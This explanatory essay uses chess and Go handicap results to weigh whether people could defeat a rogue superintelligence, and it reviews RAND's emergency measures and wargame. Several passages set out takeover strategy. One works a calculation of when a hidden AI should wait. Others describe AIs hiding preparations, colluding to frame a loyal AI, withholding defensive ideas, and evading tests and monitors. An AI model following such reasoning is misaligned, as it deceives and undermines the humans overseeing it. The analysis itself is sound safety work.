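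The formula is less reliable for a gap this wide, because nobody plays the million games needed to check it. titotal suspects the true chance is even lower, and that winning would take a bug in the program. Human champions are less consistent than chess programs. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes a young Thai player's win over Andrey Esipenko, one of the world's strongest grandmasters. The formula predicts that a player rated 1858 would score less than one point in 100 games against an opponent rated 2700.

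titotal then took away some of Stockfish's pieces. The last column of the table converts each result into the rating of an opponent who would have done equally well with a full set. If s is the amateur's score, that rating is 1100 + 400 log₁₀((1 − s)/s).

| Stockfish plays without | Amateur's score | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1.3 million (calculated) | 3549 |
| A rook | about 2% | about 1800 |
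| Two bishops | about 50% | 1100 |
| A queen | about 90% | about 700 |

The samples are small, with ten games at queen odds and about 50 at rook odds. Still, removing Stockfish's queen turned a hopeless contest into an easy one for the human player. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity to an amateur who is sure to lose to a grandmaster. titotal replied that the same reasoning would wrongly make Stockfish the obvious winner even without its queen.

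The gap between the rook and the two bishops is odd, because players usually count a rook as five points and two bishops as six. titotal explains that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. In the opening, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and had usually lost most of the advantage before the extra rook could be used. Similarly, an army that needs six months to mobilise is of little use against an enemy that can win in three months.

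### A knight is worth more to a better player

A piece doesn't have a fixed value in rating points either. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimates of the rating gap that an extra knight would offset.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Points offset by a knight |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1100 | 200 |
| 1100 | 1400 | 300 |
| 1400 | 1800 | 400 |
| 1800 | 2400 | 600 |

Kaufman thought an extra knight was worth perhaps 50 rating points to an average eight-year-old. An extra piece helps masters more because they keep it and use it to win, while beginners soon lose it by accident. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who played without his queen, but now beats a far stronger opponent who also plays without one.

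A count of soldiers and power stations may overstate humanity's resource advantage. If governments argue for months over whether there is an emergency, they are using their resources badly. A capability gap would then hurt the defenders in two ways, because the AI would make better decisions and the defenders would get less out of what they had.

### Programs that expect mistakes

The chess program Stockfish is a poor test of how far ability can make up for a handicap, because its programmers built it to beat other programs. It chooses moves by calculating what happens if the opponent finds the best reply. When it starts without a queen, it rates nearly every move as losing, and little in its calculations favors the move that would confuse a person.

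Around the end of 2023, volunteers began adapting Leela, an open-source chess program that uses a neural network, to give odds. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program expect weaker play from its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put this version's strength without a queen at about 1800 on Lichess, a chess website whose ratings differ somewhat from official ones. The volunteers then trained networks for odds games. According to a post in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, these networks were much stronger than contempt alone.

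*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes a new network for the chess engine Leela, trained on games in which an earlier Leela played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players. The new network then gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman the same knight handicap and won 14 games, drew two and lost two, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds a move. At that handicap, the older program Komodo Dragon had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten against grandmasters.

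Even with this training, too much calculation made Leela play worse. The further ahead it looked, the better the replies it found for its opponent, until it was again playing as if against an equal. Joshi (2025) fixed this in *Search-contempt* by freezing Leela's model of its opponent after a small amount of calculation and using the rest to examine Leela's own options. The table shows how often each version won without a queen against the same opponent.

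| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Search with a frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In the last row, the two versions did similar amounts of calculation and differed only in their assumptions about the opponent. That difference amounted to roughly 450 points by the Elo formula. Against people online, the gain was about 150 points, which is still large for a change that added no chess knowledge.

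Leela's model of its opponents comes from an engine that imitates human players, using records of millions of games. There is no comparable record of governments responding to a rogue AI. An AI trained on most of what people have written might have a richer model of its opponents than Leela does, but that model might be badly wrong about how governments would act in a conflict.

Playing to an opponent's weaknesses is also risky, as Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random cannot lose in the long run, but cannot take advantage of an opponent's habits either. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every game.

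### Leela against masters

The new methods changed the results at rook odds, where Stockfish had already been hard for an amateur to beat. On 29 November 2025, strong players at a Jerusalem club played Leela in slow games, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games it played without a rook, drew eight and lost five. The humans' average rating was 2166, more than 1,000 points above titotal's. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

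Nobody beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy, a measure of how closely a player's moves match the best ones, and some people lost with over 90%. Leela usually complicated the position until its opponent overlooked something, then won by exploiting a few more small errors. The players were mostly young, so many were probably better than their ratings, which makes Leela's result a little more impressive.

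Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, had less time to think and did no better. He lost a blitz match 14 to 2 against Leela without a knight. Kaufman then suggested, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, that a match against Leela without a rook would be pretty competitive. Nakamura tried it, with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, and lost 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Nakamura had also drawn a match against Leela without its queen, in even faster games.

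Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that the project offered in March 2026 to the first titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, lost more games than he won on his first day but won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 32 to 25, and hardly anyone else managed 30%.

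These were serious players with a reason to win. The project's bots have also played over a million games, mostly casual ones on Lichess, but those results are less reliable. Ratings estimated from them probably overstate Leela's strength by a couple of hundred points. At some handicaps, few highly rated people have played it, so the estimates rely on extrapolation, and a single user supplied more than a thousand games in one group of results.

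### Time to think

Leela's advantage shrinks when people have longer to think. The Leela Chess Zero project compared the Jerusalem games with blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players, also at rook odds. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games, so the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. Even one second a move helped people in the queen-for-knight challenge, where beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

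Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, goes further and argues that blitz results prove nothing, because people at that speed make careless errors they would never make with an hour on the clock. Another participant in the discussion replied that a strong grandmaster playing blitz is about as good as a 2200-rated player with half an hour, so the results still measure something. In Jerusalem, players of about that standard lost even with plenty of time. Whittington has a better case at queen odds, where even the bots' operator agreed that people usually need to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

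People would have time to consult each other and correct their mistakes if a takeover unfolded over years, but if it unfolded over a weekend they would have little time to think, like players in blitz chess. The AI would have some control over the pace.

### Trading pieces

The easiest way to use an extra piece is to simplify the position by trading pieces. At queen odds, the amateur titotal started with 39 points' worth of pieces against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. If each side then loses its bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18 and the lead is 50%. Trades also leave Stockfish fewer pieces for setting traps. titotal played safely, traded whenever possible and won.

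Leela avoids equal trades for the same reason. Kaufman says this is right against any opponent, not just one who is easy to confuse, because being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four. Nakamura, who wanted to trade, was visibly frustrated.

No amount of trickery can overcome a big enough handicap. A chess program with only a king, for example, cannot checkmate anyone. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) notes that many amateurs lose fast games to Leela even with an extra queen. But a near-beginner who had played only about 15 ordinary games beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only two or three pieces left, the beginner could check every threat before moving.

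Defenders in a real conflict would likewise want fewer systems that an AI could reach and fewer ways for those systems to affect each other. But companies have been connecting AI agents to more and more software. Disconnecting the agents during an emergency would also hurt the people who rely on them, whereas a chess player can trade a pair of knights without hurting anyone else.

### How people beat superhuman Go programs

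In Go, the weaker side found a way to win without a handicap. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capturing stones by surrounding them and trying to control the most territory. The strongest public program, KataGo, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to defeat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second program won over 97% of its games against KataGo.

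The attacking program did this without playing Go well. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until the position was already lost, often until one move before the capture. Human amateurs easily see the danger and beat the attacking program.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that many extra stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of its games to the attacking program.

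KataGo's developer then added examples of the trick to its training, and researchers tried two other defences. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against each of the three defences. The table shows how often the attackers won when the defended program examined about 65,000 positions per move, a thousand times as many as KataGo needs to be superhuman.

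| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trick | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

The defended programs could handle the original trick, but not slight variations on it. To a person the variations all look alike, and anyone who can stop one can stop the others. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as blocking known ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. That approach made programs harder to exploit in a different two-player game, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but a specially trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

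These results are good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes no competent person would make. People might therefore beat a superintelligence by finding a blind spot, even if they could never match its general ability.

But an AI found this trick, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of KataGo's many users had discovered it in the about three years the program had been public. The attacker learned it by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo that it could query without limit. A rogue AI would not willingly give defenders such a copy of itself, though its developer might have one. KataGo also cannot learn during a match, so it kept losing to the same trick, whereas a superintelligence that survived its first mistake would probably not repeat it. A rogue AI could use the same method to look for blind spots in the defenders' AI tools.

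### Where a real conflict would favour the AI more than chess does

Unlike people, chess pieces cannot change sides. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material to the opponent's 30, but if one of the human's rooks could defect, the count would be 34 to 35. Each defection takes strength from one side and adds it to the other, which is how a few hundred Spaniards came to besiege Tenochtitlan with tens of thousands of local soldiers.

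A superintelligence might also develop a weapon that its opponents could not counter, whereas players in a game cannot add new pieces. Physical testing would slow that development.

Chess players also know when the game has started, whereas an AI could hide its preparations for a conflict. One of titotal's readers argues that it would never reveal itself while it was weak. If it waited until companies had put it to work throughout the economy, as Karnofsky suggests, it might no longer start with such a large disadvantage in resources.

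Whether waiting pays depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning if it acts today and a 30% chance if it acts in a year. It has a 20% chance of being caught in the meantime, and if that happens its chance of winning falls to 5%. By waiting, it would win with a probability of

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25,

so it should wait. In this example, it would do better to act at once only if next year's chance were below about 11%. An AI that expected people to keep giving it more power would thus have a strong reason to stay quiet, unless it feared that its developer would replace it first.

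Finally, humanity might not get a second chance after losing to an AI, whereas chess players can practise. titotal lost or drew about 50 games at rook odds before winning one, and Xiong said that practice against Leela had helped him win the prize. Developers might also go on building AIs that could try again after earlier ones failed. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the same as titotal's at rook odds, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 50 succeeded. People could lower that chance by learning from each failed attempt, provided they noticed it.

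### Where it would favour people more

The handicap in a real conflict could be much larger than starting a chess game without a queen. If people caught a rogue AI early, it might have only one data centre, with electricity supplied by its enemies, to use against the world's armies. titotal observes that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". War also allows tactics that would be cheating in chess, such as unplugging the computer.

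Leela also knows the rules completely, so it can easily practise millions of times. An AI could not rehearse a takeover this way. It would have to guess how soldiers, voters and markets would react, and a wrong guess early on might expose it. Unclear rules could also help it, since it might find options that nobody had thought to forbid, but it could learn whether they worked only by trying them.

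Hidden information can help the defenders as well as the AI. They can monitor the AI without telling it how, or give it a fake opportunity to escape and watch what it does. An AI that cannot tell a test from a real opportunity may have to pass up some real ones. Leela does not have this problem, because both players in chess can see the whole board.

In chess, the weaker player also has to work alone, a rule that would not apply in a war. Anyone who consulted Stockfish during the Jerusalem games would have won easily, and the organisers took care to prevent this.

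### Why there is no threshold

Odds games cannot provide a figure for the lead in ability that an AI would need to overcome, for example, a thousandfold disadvantage in resources. There are no past conflicts from which to calculate a superintelligence's rating. Resources also have no common unit, because ten power stations and ten infantry divisions are not interchangeable the way a rook and five pawns roughly are.

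Ability may not fit on a single scale. The program that beat KataGo in 97% of games should be rated about 600 points above it, but the program also loses to amateurs, which should put it far below KataGo. If wins can form a cycle like this, we can't predict who would win from any single measure of the capability gap.

How much ability it takes to outweigh a gap in resources also varies from game to game. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the leading human Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a handicap of only two stones, apparently without exploiting its blind spots. In fast chess, by contrast, nearly every grandmaster who took up the March challenge lost with a queen against a knight. No one could have predicted either result from how superhuman the programs were. A contest for control of the world is too unlike both games for anyone to say which is the better guide.

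Even within chess, the exchange rate between ability and resources has changed quickly. When Leela first gave up its queen for a knight, its Lichess rating was about 2250. By March 2026 it was about 2800, although part of the rise came from measuring it in faster games. The pieces and rules stayed the same, and volunteers improved the program mainly by training it to anticipate how its human opponents would play.

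## Could people defend themselves, with or without AI of their own?

The players who faced Leela in Jerusalem had to work alone, but defenders in a real conflict could work together. A 1999 chess game tested how much that helps. Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Four young experts recommended moves, and the voters could discuss them on a forum and consult chess programs. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

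Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was already the US women's champion, deserves much of the credit for how well the crowd played. She collected everyone's analysis in one place, and the voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis showed that the position was a draw until move 54, when Krush recommended a losing move and the voters chose it over another adviser's suggestion that would have held the draw. Five moves later, some disgruntled voters campaigned for a deliberate blunder. It won the vote, but Microsoft, which hosted the game, threw out the result because of ballot stuffing.

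In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses this game to argue that human minds combine poorly. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. He estimates that their brains had roughly 10^18 connections between neurons, compared with Kasparov's 10^14, yet they lost. AIs in their place could have copied the best player's skill to all the others, while people could only describe their ideas in words. He adds in a footnote that the evidence is much weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was reading the voters' forum during the game.

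A more recent crowd did better. Its game against Magnus Carlsen, which was open to anyone, began on 4 April 2025 and lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* (TarjeiJS) reports that the crowd had five coaches and drew in 32 moves. It nearly gave away a piece on the fifth move, when 35% voted for a blunder and a better move won by only about 700 votes. Afterwards the crowd became more organised, looked for its own likely blunders in advance, and traded pieces where it could.

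A majority vote magnifies any small tendency among the voters. Suppose 5,000 people choose independently between a good move and a bad one. If each has a 52% chance of choosing well, the majority will be right about 99.8% of the time, but at 48% it will be wrong just as often. Crowds therefore do well on questions that most people get right, and badly on subtle ones unless they listen to someone who understands the subject.

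Both crowds also had grandmasters advising them, so the champions they faced were not far ahead of the best players on the crowd's side. The best chess programs are more than 700 rating points above Carlsen, and 143,000 people without computers would be very unlikely to hold one to a draw. Defenders would want AI of their own against an opponent that far ahead.

### Do people and AI do better together?

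Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of many experiments on this question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They repeated the exercise for newer AI two years later, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) explain in *AutoAnalysis*. Both reviews measure the difference between a team and a competitor working alone as

g = (team's average score − competitor's average score) / s,

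where s is the standard deviation of the scores. A positive g means that the team did better.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the person or the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average team of a person and an AI beat about 70% of people working alone. But on average, the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done better alone than the team did. The last figure for 2026 is based on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself.

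*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that in the earlier review, people often made results worse when the AI was better than they were. They may accept a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative, reject a right one because they do not understand it, or stop paying attention after many good answers. Teams in the 2026 review did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

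The results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents also carried out most of the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. None of the experiments pitted people against a hostile AI. Still, both reviews suggest that people cannot count on improving a strong AI's work by supervising everything it does.

In a fast-moving conflict, the defenders' AI might fight best without human interference, but they would have to be confident that it was on their side. People may be more useful for checking its loyalty than for improving its decisions.

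### When is a lead decisive?

The defenders' prospects therefore depend on the gap in capability between the hostile AI and the best AI they can trust. A company might own a system as capable as the hostile one but have to leave it switched off if it couldn't trust it.

Forecasters usually measure an AI lead in months. How much a month is worth depends on the pace of progress. If some measure of ability doubles every d months, a side that is L months ahead leads by a factor of

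2^(L/d).

| Ability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | about 4,100 times |

The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, which is closest to the middle row. An intelligence explosion might look more like the last row. A delay that hardly matters at today's pace could then leave the defenders hopelessly behind, although nobody knows how a 64-fold lead on some test would translate into military strength.

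A lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, its leaders did not want another world war, and Soviet spies helped shorten the monopoly. An AI with a year's lead in weapons design would also need time to build the weapons.

If a government controls the most capable AI, a rival can catch up by stealing its weights. Stealing a rogue AI's weights would help defenders much less, because they would get another copy of the same untrustworthy system. They would gain more from learning how its developer had trained it, since they could use the same methods to train an AI with different goals.

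The AI might also struggle to extend its lead. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical rogue AI that considers designing a successor too risky. Human developers do not know how to guarantee that a new AI will share their goals, and an AI at about their level might not know either. The rogue AI might instead flee its developer and try to survive as it is. The defenders could then catch up, provided their own next system was trustworthy.

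Nuclear weapons make it harder for one country to dominate the rest. An attacker would have to find its rivals' submarines, intercept their missiles or disable their command systems, and be almost certain of success. A superintelligence might make this possible, but a single missed submarine could still destroy several cities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster, however the race to advanced AI turns out. They recommend making US AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

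Nuclear deterrence would work less well against a rogue AI. A threat has to endanger something the enemy values, and copies of the AI running on ordinary servers in a dozen countries would be hard to target without killing the people around them. If the AI still needed power stations and chip factories, people could threaten to bomb those, but they would also be harmed by losing them.

### Would defences improve as fast as attacks?

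Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks better technology would also help defenders. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In its darker ending, the US government and a fictional company called OpenBrain trust superintelligent AIs that secretly have other goals. The AIs gain control of the world and then wipe out humanity with a biological weapon. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) quotes Buterin's objections and answers them one by one.

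Buterin accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument, including its rapid progress. But he argues that a world with such advanced technology would have much better defences:

- **Disease.** Buildings would have sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps. People might even wear a device that made medicines and injected them as soon as an infection appeared.
- **Hacking.** Computer systems would become harder to break into, since AI could help defenders as well as attackers.
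- **Manipulation.** People would have AI assistants that ran on their own devices and were loyal to them.

Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some filters by then. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because an AI could take over any central authority powerful enough to catch every attacker.

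Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could block any particular attack in this way. He doubts such a rival would exist, because the leading AIs might have arranged a merger or driven other companies out of business. If the trustworthy AI were six months behind, he fears it would lose, because the leader could think of an attack it had missed or sabotage its defences. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

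Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might progress, replies in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems fine if it takes years to build the infrastructure for a takeover. A simple model helps to show what they disagree about. Suppose a hostile AI needs A months to prepare an attack. The defenders' AI reaches the same level L months later, and the defence takes D months to install. The defence will be ready in time if

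L + D < A.

If the attack requires a robot army that takes 24 months to build, defenders who are six months behind have almost 18 months to prepare, but a pathogen that takes only three months to develop would be ready before they could start. Davidson's optimism therefore depends on attacks being slow, or on people installing defences before they see the need for them. Filters and lamps are well suited to this because they also work against ordinary diseases.

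Yudkowsky doubts that people would prepare early enough. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He adds that even Covid-19 did not lead to a ban on risky virus research or to massive investment in defences. Few people had foreseen the chatbot delusions, so that example is weak evidence about dangers that people have discussed for years. Anthropic's search for software flaws is a better test. The defensive AI arrived early, but repairs did not keep up with the flaws it found.

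Buterin thinks that a pathogen would be unlikely to wipe out humanity at once and that a much messier conflict would still be worth fighting, though he does not claim that people would win easily. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He says his team kept the story simple, and that a real conflict might look more like a messy war. But he thinks that if companies and governments already trusted the hostile AI, it would be more skilled than its opponents and hold a stronger position.

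Protecting people from sudden attacks would also not be enough to win a war. France might keep its power grid running and its citizens healthy, but it would still have to defeat robot armies built by the AI in the world's two largest economies. Armed forces could buy AI from several companies, so that no single system commands every unit. That would give the defenders a chance if some of those systems stayed loyal.

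### Which AI systems would be on the human side?

The defenders' own AI might be part of the attack. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who commented on the exchange, notes that in *AI 2027* the AIs planning the attack would also invent the defences. If a good air filter would ruin their plans, they could design a bad one or never design one. Demski thinks adding more companies might not help much, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

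Davidson suggests a way to test whether an AI is withholding ideas for protecting people. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ideas, and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some reason to suspect the AI of holding back, and could train it to stop. The test could catch the AI only if it hid ideas that people were able to think of, and the training might just teach it to hide ideas more carefully.

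Kokotajlo expects the company's employees to react to an AI that seems suspicious as the public reacts to OpenAI today. Most people would not want OpenAI's leaders to gain unaccountable power, yet OpenAI can ignore many of the reforms that outside experts would recommend. Some people consider this sinister and others find it normal, so nothing happens. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company has far more control over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if all the staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted it.

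The more AI systems people can consult, the more likely it is that at least one is loyal. If three systems each have an independent 50% chance of being loyal, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one is. But the defenders also have to work out which one. If two of the three are plotting together, they can both accuse the third, and a majority vote among the AIs would wrongly identify the loyal one as disloyal.

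People would need evidence that they could check for themselves. Catching an AI trying to copy its own weights would be fairly convincing, as would showing that it had pretended not to know the answer to a question. A careful AI would avoid leaving such evidence, but would have to give up some useful plans to do so. The forecaster Eli Lifland adds that it might also have to keep people from discovering how to evaluate an AI's goals. He thinks a superintelligence could probably manage this, while a system only somewhat better than people might find it a serious constraint.

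One hostile AI might also betray the others. A commenter named GideonF argues that it could get a better deal from humanity than from the other AIs, for example 80% of all future resources instead of a third. Finnveden doubts that people would offer that much, or that anyone would believe them if they did. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, says the deal would be worthless because people could not enforce it. If they asked the AI for tools to check that it was keeping its word, it could supply tools that did not work.

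Ruthenis is probably right about a superintelligence that no longer needs people. A weaker AI that expected the plot to fail might still expose it in return for something people could deliver at once, such as money or a guarantee against being deleted. The conspirators would also have trouble trusting each other, since each would be planning to break every agreement it had made with humans.

Defenders could avoid some of these problems by relying on older, weaker AI systems, which are less able to deceive them. But their AI would then be even further behind the enemy's. A system good enough to stop a superintelligence might be as hard to check as the superintelligence itself.

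### RAND's emergency measures

If prevention failed, governments might try to attack the AI's hardware and connections. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three ways to do this. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, threatens a catastrophe and can keep running without human maintenance. He considers only measures that the United States could take quickly and alone, and that would have a global effect.

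The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long.

A single pulse stays above three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover.

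Nobody knows how much equipment a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and the buildings that house large data centres may give good protection. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that such an attack is probably unworkable.

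Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet was designed to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

| Method | What the United States would need | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the routes that connect networks | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably foreign | Finding routes through smaller or private networks |
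| Stopping the root servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Using the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnecting cables and the sites where networks meet | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites worldwide | Using satellites and private links |

The root servers look like the easiest target, but most lookups would fail only after about a day because many other computers keep copies of the servers' records. Physical disconnection would be slower, but disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of undersea cables would probably be enough to disrupt most internet traffic. Any of these methods would at best stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and delete those copies, without the internet to organise the work.

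The third measure is to release other programs against the AI. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Others, called "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete copies of the AI. He thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other two measures, although nobody has built them for this purpose.

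An AI built to hunt a rogue AI would have a major advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But the hunter might need a lot of independence to beat an opponent that accepted no restrictions, and that independence would make it harder to control. Even an off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

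Vermeer concludes that governments have no reliable way to defeat a rogue AI once it has spread worldwide, so they should plan for such a crisis together and try to prevent it. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better options if people knew where the AI was running. These measures would work best early, while there were few copies to find.

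*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another RAND paper, takes the more hopeful view that it is possible to design practical safeguards that would protect essential US infrastructure from a superintelligence. If that worked, people would also be safer from criminals and hostile governments using AI, and they would not have to make sure that every AI in the world was trustworthy. But the safeguards would have to withstand attacks that their designers had not foreseen.

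### Would the defenders know who was attacking?

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials, acted as the president's senior national security advisers.

At the start, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried it out. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

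During the first part, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

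The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. If either country mistook an AI's attack for the other's, the two countries best placed to stop the AI could end up at war. A hostile AI would therefore have reason to plant false evidence against one of them.

The RAND team wrote the uncertainty into the story, so the exercise is not evidence of how hard it would be to identify a real attacker. It is better evidence of how much would depend on the answer. Officials would probably also start with a strong expectation that any large attack came from people. Suppose they gave a rogue AI a 1% chance of being responsible, and then found evidence ten times as likely if an AI had done it. Their estimate should rise only to

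(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99),

or about 9%. They would need evidence roughly 100 times as likely under that explanation before they should think it as probable as not.

Some measures would make sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested better protecting essential infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own most of this equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. A few players thought the off switches would have to be physical, because an AI that controlled a machine's software could ignore a command to stop.

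Once players knew they faced a rogue AI, many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because the AI had already spread so far. In one run, they realised they could no longer trust ordinary phone and computer networks for coordinating their response. In two others, players discussed what the public should do. Some wanted civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others warned that people might wreck equipment they needed to survive. Players in every run wanted a way to contact China about a rogue AI, preferably set up before any crisis.

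### Would people notice in time?

The players in RAND's exercise knew from the first minute that something was wrong. In reality, people might take longer to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm nine days after its agents started using stolen credentials. If a rogue AI doubled its number of copies every day, it would have 512 times as many after nine days, provided it could find enough suitable hardware.

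According to Yudkowsky, individuals can react within minutes or even seconds, but governments and large organisations take weeks or months. A security engineer who spots an intrusion might therefore disconnect a server the same afternoon, long before several countries could agree on a response. Governments could respond faster by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.

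An AI would be easiest to notice if it had to grow quickly, because fast growth uses a lot of hardware and leaves more traces. Slower growth would give defenders more time, but the extra time would help much less if they had asked the hostile AI to do the monitoring or to train its replacement.
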